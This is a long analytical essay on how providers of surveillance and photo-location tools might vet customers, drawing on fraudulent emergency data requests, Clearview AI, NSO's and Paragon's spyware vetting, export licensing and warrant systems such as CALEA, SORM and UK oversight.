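Technology companies have dealt for years with strangers claiming to be police. An officer who wants a customer's data normally sends a subpoena or a warrant. In an emergency, the officer can instead declare that someone may be hurt or killed without the information, and the company may then hand it over. Criminals abuse this route by sending false requests from hacked government email accounts. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (November 2024) warned US companies that the practice was growing.

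The volume of requests makes careful checking hard. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that Verizon, the US telephone company, received more than 36,000 emergency requests in the second half of 2023, or roughly 200 a day. They were among more than 127,000 police demands for customer data, and Verizon provided records in about 90% of cases. Kodex, a company that screens such requests for about 60 technology firms, processed 1,597 emergency requests over a year, and 485 of them (30%) failed a second check. That is not a fraud rate, because some of the 485 may have come from real officers who filled in a form badly. Kodex also suspended nearly 4,000 police users in that year, 460 of them from US agencies.

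Criminals have used data from false requests to extort women and children, according to Engadget's *Hackers are reportedly using emergency data requests to extort women and minors*, and misuse of a location tool could cause similar harm. PayPal refused one false request that cited a child-trafficking investigation and included a case number. A provider of a location tool would find such a request especially hard to refuse, because the tool exists to help with those investigations.

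The FBI advises companies that doubt a request to contact both the sender and the agency the sender claims to represent. A company should look up the agency's number independently, since an impostor can supply a false one. Kodex rates each official by their history, so someone who has sent valid requests for years ranks above someone sending a first emergency request. This helps against new fake accounts but could backfire when a criminal takes over an established official's account and benefits from that official's good record.

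Better screening has not ended the problem. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account* that the British financial company Revolut had given customer data to people who sent emergency requests from a genuine government email account. They seem to have picked wealthy customers, many of them in cryptocurrency businesses. Checking the email domain would not have stopped them, and neither would checking that the agency exists. If the account also required a physical security key held by the real officer, someone with only a stolen password would have more trouble using it. Checking the account therefore matters as much as checking the person.

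### Clearview AI's customers

Clearview AI sells a face search engine built from billions of pictures it copied from the web. In early 2020, when the company was presenting it as a tool for law enforcement, BuzzFeed News obtained its client list and reported that people at more than 2,200 organisations had accounts or had tried the service, including Macy's, Walmart and the National Basketball Association. The New York Times reported that a billionaire supermarket owner had used it to identify a man his daughter was having dinner with. Clearview had also given free trials to individual police officers, and some of their departments said they hadn't known.

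Clearview told a court in May 2020 that it would cancel accounts that did not belong to government bodies. Two years later it settled a lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group. The settlement permanently barred Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals in the US access to its face database. It also stopped sales to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years, and ended trial accounts for police officers who did not have their employers' approval.

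The settlement forced Clearview to check whether a customer is the kind it claims to serve and whether the employer has agreed, two of the checks that Anthropic asks for in computer security. Both changes are worthwhile and would have stopped the supermarket owner. But police forces elsewhere in the US could remain customers, and the new account rules did not stop an officer with an approved login from looking up a neighbour.

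### What a badge leaves open

The usual objection to know-your-customer checks is that a badge proves who someone is but not why they want access. This objection largely holds when the checks are compared against four kinds of user who should not have access.

| Check | Impostor with forged papers | Criminal using an officer's stolen login | Rogue official | Persecuting institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
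| Photo ID and live selfie | Usually stopped | Not stopped, unless the provider repeats the check | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Agency confirms employment | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Supervisor confirms the case | Stopped | Usually stopped | Stopped, unless the official invents or borrows a case | Not stopped |
| Security key at sign-in | Not stopped | Usually stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

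The last column is the worst case, because the supervisors who would confirm the investigation are the ones who opened it. Supervisor confirmation gives some protection against rogue officials, but a provider that requires it for every search will slow down the honest majority of officials.

Confirming that a user works for an agency most people would call legitimate isn't enough to decide whether to grant access. 404 Media reported that GeoSpy's founder shared a video showing how the tool could be used in relation to undocumented immigrants in sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement. He mentioned Los Angeles in particular. A homicide detective and an immigration officer there would both pass every check in the table, so the provider has to decide whether to serve both based on what each would use the tool for.

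Identity checks are still useful against people with badges. An official whose account is tied to his real name and face knows that a search for a former girlfriend will be traced back to him, which should deter some officials. A persecuting institution has to apply under its own name or find a front. If it applies under its own name, the provider can ask about its record and its country's, which it couldn't do with an anonymous customer. The identity check is worth the small burden mainly because the other controls can't work without the customer's name. A provider that does nothing more will keep out only the less capable impostors.

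### Investigators outside government

A "government customers only" rule is the easiest to check, but it wrongly refuses many legitimate investigators. Journalists used GeoSpy to counter disinformation in Ghana before it closed to the public, according to SlashGear's *What Is GeoSpy AI & How Does It Work?*. Its maker then began marketing it as only for law enforcement and government. Bee Maps, which supplies the company with street imagery, still lists journalists among the intended users of the company's most advanced tool. That listing is in a promotional blog, which is weak evidence, so it's unclear whether any reporter can get an account.

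Satellite images are a clearer case. On 28 February 2026 a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 175 people, most of them children. Bellingcat, the BBC and other newsrooms concluded from satellite images and videos that the missile was probably American, and a US military investigation reportedly reached the same conclusion. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reports that Planet Labs, a leading supplier, first held back new images of the region for two weeks and then withheld all of them indefinitely at the US government's request. Vantor, another supplier, restricted who could use its images but denied that the government had asked it to.

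Planet said it restricted the images because adversaries might use them for tactical advantage, which is a real risk in a war. But the reporters were investigating the same government that had asked for the restriction. Bellingcat's head of research told GIJN that without recent images his team had to qualify its findings more heavily, though older ones still helped it work out where a video was filmed. A delay like that does less harm to a historian than to a reporter whose government is denying the story that week.

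If a provider wants to admit such people, somebody has to vouch for them, and accreditation is one way to do that. The International Fact-Checking Network, based at the Poynter Institute in Florida, has outside assessors review fact-checking organisations against a published code, and Meta has required the network's approval for partners in its fact-checking programme. Accreditation of this kind suits an organisation with a website, staff and a few years of published work much better than it suits a freelancer.

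A sponsor can vouch for people whom accreditation misses. Since 2014 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has given journalists and human-rights groups free protection against attacks that knock websites offline, and it relies on civil-society organisations to help decide who qualifies. Cloudflare's staff therefore don't have to judge who is a real journalist in a country they know little about. Wrongly approving a website does little harm because it only makes the site harder to attack, but a wrongly approved user of a location tool could use it to track someone down. A sponsor for a location tool should therefore face a penalty for repeated careless vouching, such as losing its own access.

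Another option is to check an applicant's record of work, similar to Anthropic's route for small testing firms. A reporter could show published investigations, an editor's reference and a plan for handling what she finds. This would work well for established reporters but badly for exiles who publish under false names, and they may need the tool most.

Those exiles also have the most to fear from signing up. A provider that checked them properly would hold a list of hostile governments' critics, with their passports, selfies, current addresses and a record of the places they had been trying to find. Wybitul acknowledges that linking real identities to requests creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. *Revolut Gave Customer Data to Scammers After Fake Government Requests* (Waqas, 2026) reported that the disclosed data included customers' passports and verification selfies. So one false police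 request can expose the records a company collected to verify its customers. A government may also be able to get such records legally. Anthropic leaves ID images with an outside firm, Persona, and uses them only for verification, but it will disclose verification data where valid legal process requires it. Any company under a court's authority would have to say much the same.

Splitting the information between the sponsor and the provider reduces the danger. The sponsor could check the reporter's identity, keep her name and give her a login that shows the provider only which sponsor approved her. Someone who stole the provider's records would then get the searches and the sponsor's name. The searches could still identify her if they all concerned one town, so the provider should not keep them for long. The sponsor should be based outside the countries its members report on and should delete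 the passport scan after checking it.

This arrangement makes abuse harder to deal with because the provider can't tell whether a new user is someone it banned under another sponsor, and it has to ask the sponsor to identify anyone who seems to be stalking a private person. A court could also order the sponsor to identify a reporter, so the choice of country matters more than the quality of the paperwork.

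## Judging the agency and the state behind the user

Once a provider knows which agency is applying, it can examine how that agency and its government use the powers they already have. Spyware companies have faced this problem for longer than AI companies, and NSO has published the fullest answer to it. NSO sells Pegasus only to governments, so it has less reason to worry about forged papers than about whether a real ministry or police force will use the product against journalists.

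### How NSO rates a buyer

NSO adopted its procedure in April 2020. The main public accounts of it are NSO's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021) and, with some changes, its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023).

NSO starts by scoring the country from 1 to 100. Its compliance staff combine nine published indices, including Freedom House's ratings of political freedom and Transparency International's corruption index. The score reflects free expression and the rule of law, but also political stability and government effectiveness, on which a well-run dictatorship can rate highly. In 2023 the United Arab Emirates scored 18 out of 100 with Freedom House and 68 with Transparency International, where a high score means little perceived corruption. Those two scores average 43, above NSO's minimum of 25. NSO doesn't publish its weights, so outsiders can't calculate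 the score it gave the country.

Next, the staff grade the proposed deal from A to D, with D the riskiest. They consider the product, the area where the customer could use it, the type of agency and its mission, the length of the contract and the treaties the state has joined. The score and the grade together set the risk level.

| Country score | Deal A | Deal B | Deal C | Deal D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
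| Above 60 | Low | Low | Moderate | No engagement |
| 46–60 | Low | Moderate | Elevated | No engagement |
| 26–45 | Moderate | Moderate | Elevated | No engagement |
| Below 25 | No engagement | No engagement | No engagement | No engagement |

NSO raised the minimum from 20 to 25 in 2021. It also keeps a list of 58 countries it will not do business with.

NSO searches press coverage of every applicant agency, and for riskier ones it also buys reports from outside investigation firms. It asks how the agency approves surveillance and what the local law allows. It repeats this research every year, or sooner if something important changes.

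NSO's general counsel then confirms or changes the risk level. A committee of the chief executive, the head of client business and the general counsel decides whether to approve the sale, and a board committee can veto the riskiest sales. In 2021 the board committee was made up of NSO's chief executive, its executive chairman, its general counsel and two people from Novalpina, the private equity firm that had invested in it. NSO called one of the Novalpina members an independent adviser. By 2023 one of the committee's five members was an independent director, who had previously advised NSO from outside. So almost everyone who could stop a sale worked for the company or had a stake in it.

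Approved customers promise by contract to use Pegasus only against terrorism and serious crime, to obtain any warrant that domestic law requires, and not to target people for their political opinions or religion. Where local definitions of crime are too loose, NSO writes its own into the contract. Its definition of a national security threat, for example, excludes exposing government wrongdoing. This is sensible, because a government can't escape the clause by making criticism illegal.

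Enforcing the clause is much harder. NSO Group concedes that a private company can demand only so much of a sovereign government, and it says it cannot see whom a customer is targeting unless the customer lets it look. Where a customer's approval process seems weak, NSO adds a written procedure under which operators should consider whether a target is a journalist, lawyer, dissident or human-rights defender. If so, they should take extra care, but the procedure doesn't forbid them to go ahead.

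### What the vetting let through

NSO has published these figures on its refusals and on action against existing customers.

| NSO report | Sales refused over human rights | Action against existing customers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 15% of new Pegasus opportunities, May 2020 to April 2021 | Five investigations in 2020, one of which ended the contract |
| 2023 | About 10% of new opportunities since 2021 | Six customers suspended or terminated in 2022 and 2023 |
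| 2024 | More than $20 million of business | Three investigations |
| January 2026 | No figure | No figure |

The percentages understate how much business NSO turns away, because its sales staff cannot even propose deals in the countries on its excluded list. The refusals also cost it money, since the 10% of opportunities it refused after 2021 made up roughly 35% of the value on offer. If both figures cover the same period, the average refused deal was worth nearly five times the average accepted one. This is evidence that the vetting was genuine, and it also suggests that the governments least fit to have spyware may offer the most for it.

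NSO had 56 customers in 31 countries at the end of 2023, so the six it lost to findings of possible misuse within two years made up about a tenth of the total. All six had passed whatever vetting NSO did when they signed.

NSO has also said that allegations of misuse over three years equalled less than 0.5% of the times customers used Pegasus. This figure doesn't measure the rate of misuse, because Pegasus hides itself and most targets never find out, so they never complain. Of the 12 allegations that NSO reviewed in 2020, 11 came from whistleblowers outside the company, journalists or campaign groups, so the company's own monitoring found very little.

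Outside researchers have found many more abuses of Pegasus, NSO's spyware. Ron Deibert, Citizen Lab's director, told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that a Saudi operator had used Pegasus to hack the wife and the fiancée of Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist whom Saudi agents murdered in 2018. The same operator hacked other Saudi activists and a New York Times reporter who covered the case. NSO denies that its product was involved in the murder. Access Now, a digital-rights group, has listed further cases, including activists in Jordan and the publisher of the exiled Russian news site Meduza. In *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (2026), Citizen Lab found that somebody had used Pegasus to hack Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek member of the European Parliament, while he sat on the committee investigating the spyware.

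NSO's latest report makes its vetting harder to check. The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking* noted that the report, published on 7 January 2026, does not disclose how many customers NSO has, how many it refused or how many it dropped. Two months earlier, Citizen Lab's *John Scott-Railton on New NSO Group Ownership* (2025) had reported that NSO's new executive chairman hoped his connections to President Trump's government would help repair the company's image among Americans. A seller's standards can change with its owners, and outsiders now have no new figures to compare with the old ones.

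### Limits built into the product

NSO can also restrict which phones a customer reaches. It configures each Pegasus system's settings, including the number of phones and the geographical area, to match the contract and the export licence, and the customer cannot change them. NSO has long said that Pegasus does not work on phones with US numbers. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Israel had stopped Estonia, which had bought Pegasus, from using it against Russian numbers.

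The block on US numbers did not protect Americans abroad. Schneier's *NSO Group's Pegasus Spyware Used Against US State Department Officials* describes the use of Pegasus against nine State Department employees in 2021. Reuters reported that they worked in Uganda or on Ugandan matters and had foreign phone numbers. NSO said it had no indication that the hackers had used its tools, but it cancelled access for the customers concerned while it investigated. It has since added an email address check to stop customers from targeting certain officials, and a blocklist of devices from which Pegasus removes itself.

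These limits protect countries and official posts because a phone number shows its country and an email address can show an employer, but nothing comparable identifies a journalist. In 2021 NSO Group said it had not yet determined whether any technical measure could stop customers from targeting vulnerable groups. Somebody could compile a blocklist of dissidents' phones, but if it leaked, it would help the governments it was meant to block.

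The provider of a photo-location tool could give each police force precise answers only within its own country. An Iranian officer with a photograph taken in Brooklyn would get nothing useful. A detective with a picture of a kidnapped child may not know which country it was taken in, so the tool could name the country for her and refer her to the police there. The limit would protect exiles, but not dissidents who live under the government looking for them.

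### Permission from the seller's government

When a sale needs an export licence, the government of the seller's country also judges the buyer. Most licensing systems for surveillance technology start from lists made under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement among 42 states. In 2013 its members added systems that deliver and control "intrusion software", which covers products like Pegasus. The arrangement is mainly meant to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms and sensitive technology. Each state makes its own licensing decisions, and the arrangement does not oblige any state to refuse a sale because the buyer persecutes people.

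The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, can require a licence to export surveillance products that are not on any control list. An exporter needs a licence if a national authority tells it that the buyer may intend to use the product for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that discovers this risk through its own research must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

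This clause matters for AI tools because official lists take years to include new products, but it covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. A general chatbot that can work out where a photograph was taken almost certainly falls outside that definition, but a specialist tool sold to security services might be covered. The clause also applies only to goods leaving the EU, so it could not have stopped an Israeli company from selling spyware to an EU government.

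Governments publish little about how often they refuse surveillance export licences. In 2017 an investigation led by the Dutch news site De Correspondent counted at least 317 licences that EU governments had granted since 2014 and 14 that they had refused. Their refusal rate was about 4%, compared with NSO's 15%. These rates don't show whether governments or NSO are stricter, because exporters rarely apply for licences they expect to be refused. It is more revealing that many of the licences went to countries that Freedom House rated as not free.

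Israel treats Pegasus as a defence product. NSO Group needs one licence to market it to a country and another to sell it, and the buyer has to sign a declaration to Israel's defence ministry about how it will use the product. NSO says the ministry has refused several of its applications but gives no number. In November 2021 the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel had cut its list of approved buyers of cyber tools from 102 countries to 37. The shorter list left out Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Morocco, Mexico, Hungary and Poland but kept Italy, Spain and Greece.

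Serbia was not on Israel's shorter list of approved buyers either. Yet Amnesty International found in February 2025 that someone had targeted two Serbian journalists with Pegasus, according to The Record. If the operator was Serbian, either Israel made an exception or the operator still had access from an earlier sale, since shortening the list does not take Pegasus away from existing buyers.

The US Commerce Department blacklisted two Israeli firms, NSO and Candiru, for supplying spyware to foreign governments (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List*, 2021). American companies now need a licence to supply NSO with US technology, and officials refuse such applications by default (Engadget, *US bans trade with security firm NSO Group over Pegasus spyware*). The listing does not freeze NSO's assets or forbid all dealings with it.

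Executive Order 14093, which President Biden signed in March 2023, bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the US or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government, for example to enable human-rights abuses. An agency therefore has to consider what the seller's other customers do. The order does not bind state and local police forces.

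Both measures survived the change of administration, at least formally. In May 2025 US officials told reporters that the Trump administration would not seek to take NSO off the list and had no plan to rescind the order, according to Stars and Stripes (2025), which added that the listing had significantly hurt NSO's finances. The listing still stood in June 2026, when the online database SpyLedger (2026) listed no other US government designation of NSO. In a private lawsuit, a US judge barred NSO in October 2025 from targeting WhatsApp users but cut the punitive damages from $167 million to $4 million (Kovacs, 2025).

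### Selling only to democracies

Many people would use a simpler rule than a country score and sell only to democracies. Paragon, an Israeli company founded in 2019, built its reputation on something close to that rule. Its product, Graphite, reads the messages in a phone's chat apps and reportedly leaves the rest of the phone alone. In early 2025 a Paragon executive said the company licensed its technology to a select group of democracies, mainly the US and its allies. The company also claimed to have safeguards that other spyware firms lacked, according to *Paragon's Spyware* (Deibert, 2025).

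Paragon may have defined democracy loosely. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) traced servers it linked to Paragon's Graphite spyware and named six governments as suspected customers: Australia, Canada, Cyprus, Denmark, Israel and Singapore. Freedom House rates Singapore partly free.

Italy is a much better test, because nobody disputes that it is a democracy or that it was a customer. In January 2025 WhatsApp revealed that Graphite had targeted about 90 of its users in various countries. Citizen Lab examined phones and confirmed that the targets included two journalists and two activists. The activists, Luca Casarini and Beppe Caccia, work for an Italian group that rescues migrants at sea and have clashed publicly with the government over migration.

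Italy says it did nothing unlawful. The parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, Copasir, found that the services had lawfully monitored Casarini, Caccia and a third activist, David Yambio. Rijtano (2026) reported in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* that all three dispute the reasons given. Copasir also said it had found no evidence that the services had spied on the editor of the news site Fanpage, one of the people WhatsApp had warned. It left open who had targeted the journalists.

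Paragon cancelled its contracts with Italy's domestic and foreign intelligence services. It said in 2025 that it had done so because the Italian authorities declined its offer to help establish whether a customer had used Graphite against the editor. But Sandvik (2026), in *Waypoints*, a newsletter on the security of journalists, writes that Paragon cancelled rather than investigate. By June 2026 Paragon had still not answered the requests that Italian prosecutors had sent to Israel, according to Violante (2026), in *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana*.

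The cancellation was one of the few responses Paragon had available. Citing Wired, Sandvik reports that Paragon cannot technically detect misuse or switch off a customer that misuses the product. Paragon can instead stop sending updates, and it says the system becomes ineffective within about 12 hours without them. A seller in that position learns of abuse from the press and has to rely almost entirely on having chosen the right customers, so its promise about democracies had to take the place of several controls.

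How well the rule worked in Italy depends partly on whose account is correct. Copasir says the services used Graphite on the activists lawfully, although lawfulness under national law is only one part of the human-rights test, while the activists say a democratic government used the tool on its critics. In either case, somebody used it on two journalists, which the rule was supposed to make very unlikely.

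Rijtano interviewed spyware victims from Italy and four other European Union countries: Greece, Spain, Poland and Hungary. One was Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the election campaign against Poland's governing party while Pegasus was on his phone. He says the operators took 85,000 messages covering ten years and that national television then broadcast doctored versions of them. NSO says Pegasus cannot alter what is on a phone, but that would not have helped him, because anyone can edit messages after copying them.

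Democracy did make a difference after the abuse, because it gave victims some chance of learning what happened, whereas Khashoggi's friends could expect nothing from a Saudi prosecutor. In Greece, a court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, the company behind another spyware product, Predator, though they have appealed and nobody has identified the people who ordered the surveillance. Polish prosecutors said in December 2026 that they had charged nine people over Pegasus (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). Spain and Hungary, however, have cited state secrecy and told victims almost nothing. The chance of learning what happened therefore varies between democracies, and it comes years too late to prevent the harm.

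The New York Times reported in 2022 that the US Drug Enforcement Administration had also used Graphite. In September 2024, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a contract with Paragon's American subsidiary worth about $2 million. A week after news of the contract broke, the government issued a stop-work order so that it could check the contract against Executive Order 14093. It lifted the order in August 2025, by which time an American private equity firm had bought Paragon. Access Now pointed out that the reactivation did not show that anyone had completed the review. LAist, a Los Angeles news site, reported that a procurement notice closed out the contract on 20 January 2026. The notice doesn't show whether ICE used the software or will buy it again.

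The executive order tells agencies to consider whether a seller has removed the risk, for example by cancelling the contracts that caused it. Paragon could therefore cite the end of its Italian contracts as a reason for the US to keep buying. This gives sellers a good reason to drop abusive customers quickly and quietly, without encouraging them to find out who the targets were. Paragon's new owners may have to disclose more, since they plan to list the company on the Nasdaq around the end of 2026. Smalley (2026), in *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year*, quotes an Atlantic Council researcher who expects the listing to make accountability easier but regards it as a bad sign for efforts to limit the spread of spyware.

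### The objections to judging states

Licensing governments sometimes put their own interests first. According to the New York Times, Israel's defence ministry declined in 2020 to renew Saudi Arabia's Pegasus licence because the Saudis had abused it. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office had the decision reversed after the Saudi crown prince called him. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now told The Record that Israel had also approved sales to the UAE, Azerbaijan and Rwanda. Israel also put its own interests first when it limited what Estonia, a democracy, could do with Pegasus to avoid angering Russia.

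This is a strong objection to relying on the seller's government alone, but diplomacy can also tighten controls. Israel cut its list of approved buyers within weeks of the US blacklisting NSO Group. A company can also be stricter than its government, and NSO says it has ended dealings with customers whose export licences were still valid. But both have reasons to approve sales, because refusing loses the company money and the state diplomatic favour. A refusal that either can reverse in private is therefore weaker than one it has to explain in public.

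Country ratings also describe a whole state, while the user is one unit inside it. Italy's intelligence services and an Italian child-protection squad would share a score. NSO's procedure partly corrects for this by grading the agency's type and mission, but it starts from the country score, and if that is below 25, the agency's own record has no effect. Rating each unit would be fairer, but it would take much more work, and the unit could pass results to a neighbouring office. A hosted tool makes rating by unit more practical, because the provider can tie each account to one office and see if its searches stop looking like that office's work.

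Governments also change after the sale. Hungary bought Pegasus in 2017, when Freedom House still rated the country free, so a seller that checked the rating would have found no reason to refuse. Hungary fell to partly free in the 2019 edition. Poland kept its free rating throughout the period when, the present government alleges, officials used Pegasus on Donald Tusk's family and political allies. The files were opened only after voters removed the government then in power. Ratings lag behind events, and they measure elections and the press better than the secret work of an anti-corruption bureau.

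NSO renews its research on customers every year, which is the obvious way to catch changes in an agency or state. This works best when the seller can act on what it finds. A hosted service can sell access for a year at a time and review it after an election, a state of emergency or a purge of the courts. A seller whose product runs on the customer's machines has less control, though Paragon has some because of its product's 12-hour dependence on updates.

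*The Fight to Protect Our Phones* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, goes further and argues that no government can deploy spyware without violating Americans' constitutional rights to free speech and to freedom from unreasonable searches. If that is right, no agency should have spyware, and there is no point in sorting good agencies from bad ones. The argument is much weaker for identification and location tools. A detective can use one to find where a single picture of a kidnapped child was taken without breaking into anybody's phone, so some agencies clearly ought to have such tools.

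The best reply to these objections is that refusing access at this stage comes before the agency has harmed anyone with the tool and does not depend on the agency's honesty. A warrant also comes before the search, but a persecuting state usually appoints the judge, and courts in Poland and Spain also approved the use of spyware. Logs and cut-offs come only after the tool is in use, and with a location tool one search may be enough to cause the harm. NSO suspended or terminated six customers in 2022 and 2023, but they already had its spyware, and cutting them off did not retrieve whatever they had copied from people's phones.

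A crude refusal can therefore still be worthwhile where the evidence is strong. A security service that has already hunted exiles abroad should not get a street-level location tool, whatever it promises in its contract. NSO's record suggests that most of the hard cases are in the middle of its table, among countries with real elections, some honest police and a record of spying on reporters. Approving such a country outright is dangerous, but refusing it outright shuts out a lot of legitimate work. The sensible course is to approve particular units for a limited time and area, and to rely more on checks on each search.

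Refusing a whole state also blocks its legitimate investigations, a harm that spyware companies rarely consider. Children go missing in the 58 countries on NSO's list too, and the detectives looking for them did not choose their government. NSO's customers credit Pegasus with freeing hostages, though in anonymous testimonials that outsiders cannot check. For photographs, a provider can reduce the harm by running the search itself. A child-protection unit in a refused country could send its picture through Interpol, the international police organisation, and the provider could answer that one request without giving the unit an account. Interpol's constitution bars it from political cases, but governments have used its wanted notices to pursue critics, so the provider would still need to look at the picture before replying.

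## Requiring a warrant from an independent authority

A police unit approved to use these tools can still choose its own targets, but a warrant requirement takes some of that choice away. The officer writes down whom or what she wants to search, for which crime and why, and a judge or another outside official reviews the request before the search. The official can refuse it, ask for more information, or allow only part of it.

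To get a warrant, an officer must state her reasons before she knows what the search will find, so she can't construct them afterwards from the result. Those reasons are read by someone who gains nothing from an arrest. An outsider, such as a phone company, can also check the warrant before acting on it. A 2024 US law required FBI agents to get a supervisor's approval before searching for Americans in foreign-intelligence data. That also puts the reasons on paper, but the supervisor works for the agency that wants the information.

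If a warrant is required, an official looking for a former girlfriend would have to lie to a judge, which is usually a crime. A persecuting institution may not need to lie, because its government may have made criticism a crime or may control the judge. How much a warrant protects people therefore depends on the court, and on whether anyone checks the order before the search begins.

### Who switches on the wiretap

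In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires phone companies to build networks that the police can tap. Under its security clause, in the U.S. Code as *Systems security and integrity*, a tap inside a company's premises can start only with a court order "or other lawful authorization" and the "affirmative intervention" of one of the company's own staff. An officer brings the order to the company, and an employee reads it and starts the tap. In *§ 1.20000 Purpose* (2018), the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone companies, also requires the company's own authorisation. The Commission makes the company record each interception and who presented the order.

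Russia's system is called SORM, from the Russian for "system of technical facilities for operational-search activities". Phone companies install equipment that connects their networks to a remote terminal run by the security service (FSB) or the police. The terminal changes the password the company gives it, which shuts the company out. Interception must be able to start within 30 seconds of an officer typing a command at the terminal. Russian law requires a court order, but the officer doesn't have to show it to the company.

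| | CALEA | SORM |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law require an order? | Yes, or another lawful authorisation | Yes, except for the first 48 hours in urgent cases |
| Does the company see it? | Yes | Generally not |
| Who starts the tap? | An employee of the company | An officer at a remote terminal |
| What record does the company's equipment keep? | The company must record each tap | The rules forbid any record |

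Roman Zakharov, a magazine editor who chaired the Saint Petersburg branch of a press-freedom group, challenged SORM at the European Court of Human Rights. Although he couldn't prove that anyone had tapped his phone, the Court heard the case because the law exposed every mobile user to secret interception and gave them no effective way to complain. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), it held that Russia had violated the right to privacy.

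Much of the judgment is about what a warrant needs to be an effective restraint. Russian judges did not have to check whether there was reasonable suspicion against the target. Of three district courts that had summarised their own practice, one reported that it never refused a request, and none had ever asked the police for more evidence. The Court held that an order must identify a particular person or a single set of premises, but two of the district courts had approved interception of all phone calls in an area where a crime had taken place.

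The Court also treated showing the order to the phone company as an important safeguard. Without that step, officers can tap a phone as easily with no order as with one. The ban on records made this worse, since supervisors had nothing to compare the orders with. Prosecutors were supposed to supervise the system, but their offices also approved interception requests in criminal cases, and their inspection reports were secret.

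When Moscow's city council discussed in 2008 making agencies show phone companies their orders, the FSB and the interior ministry said that the orders were classified, so the companies could not see them. In 2000, Russia's Supreme Court had struck down a rule that companies need not receive the orders, and the ministry of communications repealed it. The ministry later said that the repeal didn't oblige anyone to show companies the orders.

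An AI provider that runs a hosted tool is in the position of the American phone company, because its staff or software can check the order before the search runs. A provider that ships the tool to a police force has built something closer to Russia's SORM, because the force can search without showing the provider a warrant, though it may well have one.

### How often judges refuse

Judges in the US and Britain refuse very few applications. American judges approved 70,069 wiretap applications and denied 42 over the half-century to 2018, according to EPIC's *Title III Wiretap Orders*. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* gives totals of 873 wiretaps authorised by federal judges and 862 by state judges, but its summary gives no number for refusals. California courts approved all 317 applications in 2025 and all 364 in 2024, according to the California Department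 of Justice's *Electronic Interceptions Report California 2025*. None of these figures includes foreign-intelligence wiretaps.

Britain has a "double lock", in which a minister or senior police chief issues a warrant and a judge called a Judicial Commissioner must then approve it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) runs this system. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) reports that the Judicial Commissioners refused 13 applications across all their powers. The Russian figures in the table come from the Zakharov case.

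| Type of request | Approved | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wiretaps, 1968–2018 | 70,069 | 42 | 0.06% |
| UK interception warrants, 2024 | 3,058 | 1 | 0.03% |
| UK warrants to hack devices, 2024 | 3,028 | 8 | 0.26% |
| Russian interception, criminal-procedure code, 2013 | 178,149 | 11,592 | 6.1% |
| Russian interception, operational-search law, 2013 | 416,045 | 4,197 | 1.0% |

In 2013 American judges refused one wiretap application and approved 3,576. Russian courts refused by far the largest share of surveillance applications, but the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia's system could not prevent careless or irregular surveillance. A high refusal rate therefore does not show that courts control surveillance effectively.

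The refusal rate is misleading because it combines two unknowns. If a share *b* of applications are bad and judges refuse a share *q* of those, the refusal rate is *b* × *q*. A rate of 0.06% could come from judges who refuse every bad application when only 6 in 10,000 are bad, or from judges who approve 99% of bad applications when 6% are bad. Judges who are known to be strict also discourage weak applications, which lowers *b* and makes their refusal rate look like that of judges who approve almost everything.

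Some evidence suggests that *b* is fairly low for American wiretaps. The average one cost $92,963 in 2025, so the police have little reason to apply on a whim. California allows them only when ordinary methods have failed, look unlikely to work or are too dangerous. The California Department of Justice explains its perfect approval rate by saying that prosecutors apply only when they have judged a tap necessary. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* similarly credits careful applicants and rigorous commissioners. That explanation may be true, but both bodies have an interest in giving it, and the approval figures would look the same if it were false.

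The Judicial Commissioners asked applicants for clarification in 93 cases in 2024, seven times as many as they refused, and approved most of those applications after an explanation or a revision. IPCO staff, rather than judges, decide most requests for communications data (records of who contacted whom and where a phone was). In 2024 they rejected 65 applications and sent 29,129 back for more work. Rejections made up 0.02% of the applications they decided, but about 9% failed at the first attempt if returns are counted.

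California's judges modified 11 of the 317 orders. Six of those were in Ventura County, where judges modified every order they granted. Judges in Los Angeles and Riverside counties modified none of their 248 orders. Perhaps Ventura's judges read more closely, or record small edits that other courts don't. An official who wanted to know whether warrants work in California would learn more by asking the Ventura and Los Angeles courts about this difference than from the statewide approval rate.

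Approval counts also don't show how many people each order affects. One Los Angeles wiretap intercepted the communications of about 2,479 people, and 3% of those communications were incriminating. The wiretap led police to seize about 324 pounds of methamphetamine, so the judge may have been right to allow it. But it counts as one approval, although it covered thousands of people whom nobody suspected.

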